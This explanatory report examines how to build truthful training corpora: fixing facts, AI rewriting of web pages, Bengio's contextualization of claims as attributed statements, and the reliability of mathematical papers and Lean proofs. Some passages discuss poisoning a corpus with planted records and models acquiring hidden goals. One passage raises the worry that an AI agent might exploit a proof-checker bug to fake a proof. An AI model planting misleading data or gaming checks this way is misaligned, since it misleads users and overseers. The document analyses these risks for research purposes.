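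The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PopQA, a test that covers many obscure subjects.

| Model | Before | Prediction penalty only | Preference part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 30% | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 39% | 13% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 24% | 13% | 16% | 50% |

For the two Qwen models, most of the gain came from ordinary training on the right answers. The training facts also came from PopQA, so the scores mainly measure how well the method fixes a chosen list of facts in a model's memory, not whether the model became more truthful about anything else. Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1, while its scores on several other tests barely changed.

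The method needs a right answer for every question, so it suits settled claims. On a contested claim, it would train the model to reject one side's answer as though it were a mistake.

### Rewriting text

To rewrite a corpus, developers give each page to a language model with instructions and train on what it writes. Some ask for an encyclopedia-style paraphrase or a set of questions and answers. Others ask the model only to clean the page by removing menus, advertisements and broken formatting.

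*AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes DataEvolve, a system in which AI models also write the cleaning instructions. In each round, one model looked for problems in 100 pages, another wrote instructions, and a third applied them to 500 pages. A fourth compared 50 of the results with the originals and gave each a score from 1 to 10. The best instructions became the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds for each of eight kinds of academic web text, the developers used the best instructions to reduce 672 billion tokens to 504 billion.

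Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.1 on 18 tests after training on the cleaned text, compared with 40.2 after training on the original. Text cleaned with instructions that had scored lower during the search led to an average of only 41.2, so the wording of the instructions mattered. The biggest gains were on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, where the score rose from 27.5, barely better than guessing, to 46.1. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the score rose only from 25.3 to 26.7. The cleaned text may therefore have helped the models handle multiple-choice questions more than it helped them learn facts. Scores on several tests of everyday language fell, perhaps because cleaning removed informal writing.

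The winning instructions for one category of medical pages forbid the model to add any clinical fact, drug name or dose that isn't in the original. The model must delete unclear parts of ambiguous passages rather than guess what they mean, and must hedge or delete medical claims that have no supporting reference. These rules are sensible, but two of the paper's examples show their limits.

One is a page of health advice that names three lakes as the main African sources of an unspecified disease. This is presumably schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection that people catch from fresh water across much of Africa. The cleaned page omits the legal notice and tidies the advice about bathing, but it repeats the claim about the three lakes without a reference or a hedge. A traveller who believed it might swim in a dangerous lake elsewhere.

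The other example contains two answers to a problem about the maximum of *n*²*x*(1 − *x*²)ⁿ between 0 and 1. One correctly places the maximum at *x* = 1/√(2*n* + 1). The other leaves out a factor of 2 when differentiating and gets 1/√(*n* + 1). When cleaning the page, the model kept both answers and improved the wrong one's grammar and formatting. It followed its instructions not to change the mathematics.

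Cleaning up a page's prose without correcting its errors may give those errors more influence. In *Formality is Favored*, a model learned two conflicting versions of facts about fictional people. It preferred the version in newspaper style to the one in social media style 60.7% of the time, and the version with good spelling to the one with bad spelling 59.5% of the time. The experiment with Wikipedia-style rewrites showed that a rewritten page is also more likely to pass a quality classifier.

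Mi and colleagues measured how much their cleaning changed the meaning of pages by comparing each page with its original. The average similarity was 0.958 for cleaned pages, 0.937 for Wikipedia-style paraphrases, 0.882 for questions and answers, and 0.619 for pairs of unrelated pages. By this measure, cleaning appears to change pages less than paraphrasing does. But a page would still be almost identical to its original if cleaning changed a treaty's date from 1922 to 1923, so these figures do not measure how often cleaning introduces errors.

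Even a low error rate would matter. At one claim per 25 tokens, the cleaned corpus contains about 20 billion claims. If the model altered one in 1,000, it would introduce about 20 million errors.

Many of those errors would probably be consistent with one another. A model that has wrongly learned that all shoes are red might "correct" every page that says Brand B's are blue. One model can make the same mistake on every page it rewrites, whereas a hundred human editors would make different ones. Such coherent errors are the kind that a model is most likely to learn from its training data. This is a serious risk for any plan to rewrite an entire corpus with one model, such as the one xAI has announced.

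Rewriting is cheaper than checking claims. At the prices assumed earlier for a small model, rewriting a training mix the size of Olmo 3's would cost about $3 million, plus the cost of processing the instructions with each page. A careful curator would spend part of the savings on comparing names, numbers, dates and words such as "not" before and after rewriting. A program can do this for every page, and people can read a sample of the changes. If the same change appears on many unrelated pages, it may reflect a bias in the model. The curator should keep the originals so they can undo such changes.

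### Choosing by kind of claim

The table uses the six kinds of claim from earlier and adds three common situations where the number or origin of the pages matters more than the kind of claim. Someone should check the new wording of each corrected claim against the evidence.

| Claim | What to do | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Provable and wrong | Correct the faulty step, or delete the passage if other pages cover it | Tidying the page without checking the mathematics |
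| Measurable and wrong | Correct the value and add any missing conditions, or delete the sentence | Deleting the whole page for one mistake |
| Empirical, with incomplete evidence | Keep the competing accounts, with their sources and dates | Repeating one side until the model treats it as settled |
| Dependent on a definition | Keep each use, and add the definition if the page makes it clear | Replacing every definition with one |
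| Dependent on time or place | Add the date and place | Deleting old pages that were accurate when people wrote them |
| Value or taste | Leave the wording alone and label the source | Turning an opinion into a fact |
| A widespread myth | Delete most bare repetitions, and keep refutations and a few originals | Deleting every page that mentions the myth |
| Found in only one source, with no way to check it | Keep it with its source, or as a record of what someone said | Repeating it, or letting a model fill in missing details |
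| Planted to mislead the model | Delete every version, and keep reports about the campaign | Relying on a warning label |

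## Recording uncertain statements as things people said

A curator who can't check a claim can keep it as a record of what someone said. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at his non-profit, LawZero, propose preparing almost an entire corpus this way. A doubtful sentence X becomes "this source said X on this date", which is true whether or not X is. The curator then doesn't have to judge most claims, and the model has to work out how likely each one is to be true.

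### Facts and communication acts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this preparation epistemic contextualization. It sorts every record in the corpus into factual observations and communication acts, which have visibly different forms. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, along with the source, place of publication and time.

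Anything that doesn't qualify as a factual observation becomes a communication act by default. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* treated even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, though it used an earlier name for the method, "truthification".

The main example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ explains why things fall by claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualized record is that the Society's FAQ contained this claim in 2025. The claim itself remains a hypothesis, and Bengio and colleagues expect a trained model to give it a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data.

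The same format works for sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" It also works for moral claims such as "torture is wrong", because people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that a particular person made one. The paper treats matters of taste inconsistently, turning "Red is the best color" into a statement about Bengio's preferences in one place and a quotation in another. The quotation is safer, as Kölbel's Matisse example showed.

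Quotations inside quotations need more care. The newspaper article about the poisoned reservoir would become a record that the newspaper reported a claim, made in a message, that the water was poisoned. If the program that prepares the corpus left out that the newspaper was only reporting the claim, an article refuting the rumour would become a second source for it.

### How the model infers what is true

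A model trained only to predict such records might learn who says what and nothing more. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it to treat the truth of each claim as a latent variable, meaning something that the data never show directly but that helps to explain them. Learning would work roughly as follows:

1. The model meets a record, such as "the manufacturer's press release said that this drug relieves migraine".
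2. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could help explain the record, such as "the manufacturer wants to sell the drug". It must always include the claim itself, "this drug relieves migraine".
3. The main component, the Predictor, gives each of these statements a probability.
4. Training adjusts the Predictor so that its probabilities explain the records well and are consistent with one another.
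5. After training, a user can ask for the probability of "this drug relieves migraine" in the form used for facts, and so avoid asking what some person would say about it.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the records and the model's prior assumptions. Suppose the prior probability that the drug works is 50%, and the corpus contains three records about it.

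| Record | Chance of this record if the drug works | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's press release said it works | 95% | 90% |
| A patient's forum post said it works | 60% | 40% |
| An independent review of trials said it doesn't work | 20% | 90% |

If the three sources make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives

P(works | records) = (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.057 / 0.219 ≈ 26%.

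A model that copied frequencies would put the probability that the drug works at 67%, because two of the three sources say it does. But the press release is weak evidence, since the manufacturer would probably have praised the drug whether or not it worked.

The model has to learn the percentages in the table from other records, based on how often press releases, forum posts and reviews conflict with measurements and with one another. Training can test the 26% figure indirectly, even though nobody tells the model whether it is right. Suppose a health agency endorses 90% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. A model that gives the drug a 26% chance of working should assign an endorsement a probability of 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1, or about 31%. A model that gives the drug a 67% chance should assign an endorsement a probability of about 63%. Over many similar drugs, the model with the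 better estimates will predict the agency's announcements better.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only one such drug in ten works, the same three records give a probability of 4%. The result also depends on whether the model recognises copies. If 100 websites reprint the press release and the model treats each as an independent source, the probability rises from 26% to 99%. Truth discovery algorithms have the same problem. The Explainer could in principle solve it by proposing that all 100 pages came from one press office, but it would have to learn to do this.

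### Whether the hidden variable means "true"

The proposal assumes that the variable labelled "this drug relieves migraine" will come to represent whether the drug relieves migraine. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts are usually the simplest explanation of what people say. A single fact about a drug can explain what doctors, patients and regulators write about it in many languages, whereas a model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each statement.

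However, "respectable sources accept X" would explain much of the same text. The two variables differ only where respectable sources are wrong, which is where a curator most needs help. In a corpus from 1930, most geologists' statements would fit the hypothesis that continents stay put. According to the paper, a hypothesis must also fit the measurements and be consistent with everything else the model has inferred, so the model can depart from a scientific consensus. It might then have rated continental drift as more likely than most geologists did, because of matching fossils and coastlines. But the model would have to find that connection itself, and the paper offers no evidence that it would. When asked after the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meanings of these variables might drift, which he could not completely rule out.

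The shortage of factual examples makes the problem worse, because most of them would come from mathematics, computer programs and the natural sciences, while many of the questions people want to ask concern politics, history or psychology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the method needs some verified claims to work. These claims mainly teach the model what a factual statement looks like, so that users can later ask about other subjects in the same form. Because the Explainer must include the truth of every claim it processes, the model would also use this form during training on subjects with no verified facts.

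Bengio expects that if the method fails on some subject, the model will give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would accurately signal its ignorance. This is a good answer for subjects with little evidence. It is less convincing if the variable has shifted from meaning that a claim is true to meaning that respectable sources accept it. The model could then give a false claim a probability near 1 and be correct that those sources accept it.

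Earlier experiments give the proposal some support, since the model trained with random reliability codes did learn to rely slightly more on one code than the other. But a curator can't get the full benefit just by writing "this source said" in front of each page. With ordinary next-token training, that is metadata conditioning, and warnings in front of planted documents did little to stop models from treating them as true. The Predictor has a different training objective, and Bengio and colleagues would train it from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. A developer who wanted the benefits they describe would therefore have to change the training method as well as the data.

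### Where to draw the line around facts

Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm. Their example of a factual record, "The Earth orbits the Sun", shows how much remains to be decided. Astronomers concluded this from many measurements, so it is not itself a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven theorem, and elsewhere they classify scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. Under the strict definition, the corpus would contain the positions of planets as facts, and the model would have to infer the orbit.

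The paper also lets the designers treat some scientific statements as facts. They could then record as fact that the Earth orbits the Sun, but they would again have to choose which claims to treat as settled. The interviewer from 80,000 Hours suggested, as part of a plan that Bengio endorsed, that an early version could include only claims that 99.9% of people would agree with. By that standard, a curator in 1500 could have recorded as fact that the Sun orbits the Earth.

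Recording a false statement as a fact is an especially serious mistake. The posterior conditions on every record in the corpus, so a statement recorded as a fact has a probability of 1, and later evidence cannot lower it. If the same statement were recorded as a communication act, other records could outweigh it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors would not make much difference. That is plausible for the model's general concept of a fact, but not for the mistaken statements or anything the model infers from them. The paper recommends checking data quality and having the system decline to answer when it is uncertain, but a false statement recorded as a fact would make the system more certain.

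Even measurements usually reach a curator as text. If a published table gives the boiling point of water in La Paz as 88 °C, the curator has observed only the table. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat, and suggested that scientific observations might need a form of their own. A cautious curator would record something as a fact only if they could repeat the check or received the reading directly from a trusted instrument. Programs and machine-checked proofs would qualify, because anyone can run them again. Most published measurements, and statements such as "The Earth orbits the Sun", would be recorded as communication acts.

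Attribution needs the same caution. "Reuters said X" is false if someone forged the article, and many web pages have no named author or reliable date. The curator can more safely record that a page at a given address contained X when the crawler visited it, and leave the author's identity for the model to infer too.

The curator still has to decide which sentences make claims about the world. The model must estimate the truth of any claim a source asserts, but "Red is the best color" is not supposed to have a truth value. "Singapore is a democracy" presumably does, once someone defines democracy. Without a definition, a well-trained model should give it an intermediate probability, but a user couldn't tell whether the uncertainty was about Singapore or about the meaning of "democracy". Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy claims to statements with a definite truth value and don't promise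 convergence on moral truth. Contextualization therefore lets a curator store contested claims without settling them, but it leaves open the philosophical questions about what an answer would mean.

### Planted and missing records

A corpus of only true records can still mislead a model if someone has chosen which records to include. Leaving out the independent review, for example, would raise the probability that the migraine drug works from 26% to 61%. Adding a fake favourable review to the three original records could do more damage, even if the corpus accurately records what the review said. If the model mistook it for another independent review, the probability would rise to 74%, because the table makes such a review eight times as likely if the drug works (80% against 10%).

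Bengio and colleagues exclude data that someone selected in order to steer the model's effects on the world. They think such an attack would be difficult, particularly after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They also expect some protection against poisoning, because a planted statement is evidence only that someone made it, and the model can consider other explanations, such as an attempt to deceive. They acknowledge that this might not stop an attack that systematically affects the training data or corrupts the contextualization program.

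The protection probably works for well-covered subjects. A thousand new pages claiming that the Earth is flat would contradict a great deal of other evidence, and a campaign to promote the idea would explain them better than a flat Earth would. But few other records would contradict a false claim about an obscure drug. A careful attacker could also build up a source's reputation with accurate statements before planting a false one, as the falsifiers did in the simulations of copy detection. Many people on the web have a motive to do this, so excluding them from the analysis leaves out one of a curator's main problems.

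### The safety argument and the word "honesty"

LawZero's larger aim is to build AI with no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues worry that models trained to imitate people or win their approval will acquire goals that nobody chose. In their design, called Scientist AI, the Predictor only estimates probabilities, training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and a separate guardrail withholds answers that seem too likely to cause harm. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They argue that the product is small, but neither number can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*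 (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) criticised treating honesty as a route to safety. Ward also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper. They define an honest act as one that gives another person good reason to trust whoever performs it, and they distinguish trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours could have relied on his regular habits to set their clocks, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. They see trust as a way of treating someone as a person. On their account, a Predictor designed to have no agency can be neither honest nor dishonest, so a safety argument can't rest on both its honesty and its lack of agency. They recommend arguing that the Predictor is reliable, as a calculator is.

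They add that even an honest AI might not act well, since it is sometimes right to lie, for example to a murderer looking for a victim. What honesty requires also depends on the speaker's role, and nobody has settled what role an AI system plays in a conversation.

This criticism does not affect contextualization. By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean that the Predictor's answers are calibrated and do not depend on their effects, and they accept that an honest answer can be wrong if the data or starting assumptions are poor. Much of the dispute about the Predictor is therefore about the word "honest". "Reliable" is more useful to a curator because it suggests an obvious check. If the model gives a probability of 26% to each of a thousand claims, about 260 of them should turn out to be true.

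### The missing experiments

LawZero does not appear to have published any test of contextualization. The one experimental paper on its research page is about whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI, so the work is evidently still at an early stage.

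Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on contextualized data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same sources. In the other, they would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether it becomes less deceptive as training continues. Fine-tuning is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. Most of the open models the team tried also did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. That makes it hard to tell whether the new method itself reduces a model's abilities.

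Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking a model about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something a person said, and checking that its answers stay consistent when the claim is paraphrased or translated. A model could pass these tests and still have learned only what respectable sources accept. To test for this, researchers could choose claims that most sources in the corpus get wrong, remove the pages that correct them, and leave in the indirect evidence against them. If the model still rated those claims as being as likely to be true as the sources did, recording them as communication acts would not have taught it to distinguish truth from what people say.

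## How reliable mathematical texts and checked proofs are

Machine-checked proofs are among the few records that a cautious curator could mark as facts. Mathematics as a whole is also the field best suited to a truthful corpus, because its claims come with stated assumptions, a reader can check a proof from 1850 without new evidence, and mathematicians who disagree about a proof usually come to agree on whether it works. But most mathematical text is ordinary prose with formulas, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how often it is wrong.

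### From forums to textbooks

Web pages and forums are the least reliable source. The forum page with two different answers to the same maximum problem is typical, since nobody has to remove the wrong one. Preparing the text can also add errors. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a reviewer who criticized a formula for the probability that an event fails. The manuscript marked failure with a bar over the event's symbol, but the program that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability that the event succeeds. The manuscript was right, and the auditors withdrew the criticism. A corpus made from PDFs could contain many such reversals, and they would be hard to spot because the damaged formula still looks normal. If authors have supplied the source file in which they typed their formulas, the curator should use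 it instead of the PDF.

Preprints are papers posted before peer review. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports how many preprints contain claims with counterexamples.

| Result | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literally false, but the intended claim is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
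| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The improvement is most likely due to many mathematicians now running their drafts through an AI model before posting them, as Gehrunger's colleagues say they do. The last figure represents only two papers, so it is very uncertain. A search for counterexamples also misses true theorems with faulty proofs.

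*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used AI to examine far more papers and flagged 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. These figures deserve little weight because the paper gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others, and it doesn't measure how often the system raised false alarms. In four of the seven papers by Leonhard Euler that it flagged, the system's own version was wrong too.

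Refereed papers are more reliable, but referees miss mistakes. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes were real in all five. Mathematicians often know about such mistakes but seldom correct them in public, so a corpus that includes the published paper will usually lack the correction. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) examines a proof whose journal version repeated every mathematical problem that the auditors had found in the preprint. The auditors concluded that the proof needed repair, not that the theorem was false.

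Even the best journals print theorems that are false if taken literally. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 recent papers into a formal language. Seven were false as printed because of a missing assumption, usually a trivial one. One gives an upper bound for a positive quantity that includes log ℓ as a factor, so the bound is 0 when ℓ = 1 and the inequality fails. A specialist would assume ℓ ≥ 2 without noticing, but a program that checks the theorem word for word would mark it false.

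Some errors are much more serious. Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov about higher-dimensional algebraic structures. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true. Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection, and he continued to believe the theorem until 2013. A curator who trusted the more famous author would have kept the false theorem for 15 years. Such experiences led Voevodsky to work on computer-checked proofs.

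The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, states that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. Wolfgang Engel and Beniamino Segre published faulty proofs in the 1950s, and many others followed. In 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. A curator can now mark as wrong any paper that claims to prove the conjecture in every dimension, without finding the mistake. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, so proofs limited to that case still need individual checks.

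Textbooks are probably the most reliable mathematical prose, because thousands of students work through the arguments and later editions correct mistakes. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it rests more on the number of readers than on the author's expertise. Experts wrote FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI, but it had few readers. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), FrontierMath's owners revised 135 of its 350 problems and removed another 12 (42% in total) after an AI-assisted review.

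Mathematics in papers from other fields needs to be checked separately. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers about AI, and that 54% of the mistakes involved mathematics or formulas. The amount of unchecked text is also growing quickly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that arXiv, the main preprint repository for mathematics and physics, received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, up 53% from 2022. Authors often correct their preprints there, so a curator should take the latest version and keep any note explaining what changed.

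### What a proof checker certifies

A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in a computer language such as Lean. A program called a proof checker then verifies that every step follows from earlier ones and, ultimately, from a short list of axioms. Many Lean projects build on mathlib, a library of definitions and proofs that human experts review.

The checker certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't certify that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the problem with a faulty version much like this one:

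```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as properly written, but no proof of it will pass the checker. Adding the conditions *a* > 0 and *b* > 0 fixes it.

This kind of mistake tends to reveal itself, because the proof never arrives. A misstatement that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous:

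```
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (k : n < 2) :
    0 = 1 := by omega
```

Here `omega` is a routine that handles simple arithmetic. Lean accepts this as a proof that 0 = 1 for every number that is both greater than 2 and less than 2. There are no such numbers, so the theorem is true but uninformative. In a long project, two contradictory assumptions may be thousands of lines apart.

Just reading a formal statement can be a large task. An AI system has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills more than 10,000 pages. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and most of them come from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since a small mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false. However,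 a successful proof would not reveal a mistake that made the statement trivially true.

Proof checkers can have bugs. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, and in 2026 people used AI models to find several errors in it and in other checkers. Some feared that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean now comes with four extra kernels (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming set theory is consistent. It can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. A curator can therefore recheck a collection of ordinary size with several kernels in little computing time, and mistranslated statements are a bigger concern than kernel bugs.

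### How often formal statements match the originals

Several projects have measured or recorded mismatches between formal statements and the mathematics they are meant to express.

| Formal statements | Translator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 494 statements from 20 optimisation papers | AI agents | 473 (96%) faithful before correction |
| 50 main theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* | Human experts | 39 (78%) free of translation mistakes when an AI audit began |
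| 3,604 statements in the Formal Conjectures collection | Many contributors | 511 corrections so far |
| 290 theorems from OpenAI's October 2026 release | AI | About 38 (13%) don't state the paper's main theorem |

The first row comes from *Paper2Lean* (2026), the next two from Browning and colleagues, and the last from Xena. These results don't show that AI agents translate better than experts, because the experts translated only main theorems from some of the hardest papers in mathematics, while the agents' 494 statements included many minor ones. The experts had reviewed their own work before the AI audit found the 11 mistakes, which suggests that human review alone is not enough.

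The optimisation papers contained about 25 statements each. With a 96% success rate per statement, only about a third of the papers would be free of mistakes if mistakes occurred independently.

*EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a library of formal results in economics and computation, reports that matching the formal statement to the original causes the most problems. A typical mistake is to assume a claim that the code is supposed to prove. The project's reviewers have a language model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original paper, and a person then compares the translation with the original statement. A curator could use the same check.

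Software engineers already knew that a formal proof can show that a program meets its specification even when the specification is wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that errors in the specification can be as dangerous as bugs in the program.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct statements.

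Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but a count made after one day mostly reflects how quickly people found errors. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more would probably turn up. Some evidence suggests that AI-written mathematics can be good. The human audit mentioned earlier covered 18 documents by OpenAI's AI and confirmed no substantive error in their main results.

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn ones did, which is encouraging, but having code doesn't guarantee that the whole manuscript is correct. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, found that many of the manuscripts differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant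 ways.

A curator should attach the label "checked" only to the exact statement that the checker verified, and treat the rest of the manuscript as a preprint. It also helps to record which results depend on which others, so that a curator who corrects one result can find the others it affects. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, shows that rechecking after a correction can be cheap. In one example, after authors corrected a false lemma, the system rechecked only that lemma, in 17 minutes and for $5.06.

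### Theorems that assumed something false

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof. The refutation also rules out a stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH.

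Many theorems in computer science assume one of these hypotheses. In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH holds, no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two texts (the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other) much faster than in quadratic time. That theorem is still true, because "if A, then B" doesn't become false when A does. But teachers used it to explain why people shouldn't expect a much faster algorithm, and it no longer supports that conclusion, though the refutation doesn't provide a faster algorithm.

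In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which others rechecked with con-leche, as Breitner recounts. The conclusions of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis holds" are therefore now proved. A curator can't treat theorems that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis the same way, because a proof of the original doesn't by itself settle the generalised version.

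| Sentence in an older text | Status after November 2026 | What the curator should add |
|---|---|---|
| "If the ETH holds, this problem needs exponential time" | True, but no longer evidence about the problem | A note that the ETH is false |
| "This problem needs exponential time", with the ETH as an unstated assumption | Unsupported, though possibly true | The missing assumption and the same note |
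| "Most researchers believe the ETH" | True when written | The date |
| "If the Riemann hypothesis holds, this estimate is correct" | True, and so is the estimate | A note that the hypothesis now has a proof |

Deleting the older texts would remove correct theorems and useful methods of proof. The hardest claims to find are those that depend on a hypothesis the page never mentions, because a search for its name misses them. A proof checker won't help either, since a Lean theorem that assumes the exponential time hypothesis still passes. The curator has to trace the claim to the paper that first proved it and check what the proof assumes.

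### How much mathematical text there is

Formal proofs are a tiny part of the text available for training. The table compares several collections with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb. The figures for Lean code are rough because they assume 15 tokens per line.

| Collection | Size | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 2.5 million lines, or 38 million tokens | 0.0003% |
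| Tau Ceti | Over 3 million lines, or 45 million tokens | 0.0003% |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Over 13 million lines, or 195 million tokens | 0.001% |
| Lean Pool | 14.9 million lines, or 223 million tokens | 0.001% |
| A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem | Over 50 million lines, or 750 million tokens | 0.005% |
| OpenWebMath (2023) | 14.7 billion tokens | 0.1% |
| Training mixture for the Violetto model (2026) | 346 billion tokens | 2.3% |
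| MegaMath (2025) | 371 billion tokens | 2.5% |

OpenWebMath and MegaMath are public collections made up largely of mathematical web pages. Lean Pool brings together 406 formal projects, and de Moura gives the sizes of the other Lean collections. Mathlib is estimated to have about a hundredth as many tokens as the English Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the Olmo 3 pool. Some people in the Lean community propose libraries of more than a billion lines, but a billion lines would be only about 0.1% of the corpus.

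The machine-written proofs also contain less than their size suggests. The Courtade–Kumar proof is 20 times as long as mathlib but establishes one theorem in information theory. Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and the code is not designed for reuse. A curator who wants a model to learn many true statements would do better to start with mathlib, and can leave out the huge proofs or sample from them lightly.

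The large collections are thousands of times bigger than mathlib, but most of their text has never been through a proof checker. Mathematics can therefore supply either a small amount of extremely reliable text or a few hundred billion tokens of ordinary reliability. These differences in size and reliability don't show whether either kind improves a model's answers on other subjects.

### The Violetto error audit

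Since nobody can check hundreds of billions of tokens by hand, the developers of Violetto, a small mathematics model, estimated error rates from samples. About 46% of their mixture was problems with answers, 19% was AI-written textbooks, lecture notes and dialogues, and 35% was web pages, of which about two-fifths were AI rewrites. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe the audit, which went as follows:

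1. Draw documents uniformly at random from each source.
2. Have a language model judge whether each document contains a clear logical or mathematical error, and write down its reasons.
3. For problems with answers, work out the answer again and compare it with the one given.
4. Calculate the error rate for each source, with a confidence interval, and use it to decide whether to include the source.

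Having a model check a random sample of documents is a sensible way to estimate a corpus's error rate in any subject where the model can check the claims, and it requires few resources. If the model found errors in 20 of 400 sampled documents, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. If the model overlooks a common kind of mistake, a larger sample will only make the wrong estimate more precise. The curator should have mathematicians check some of the model's verdicts, including some on documents that passed.

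The audit also accepts or rejects whole sources. If a source with an error rate of 3% passes, its faulty documents enter the corpus unless another filter removes them.

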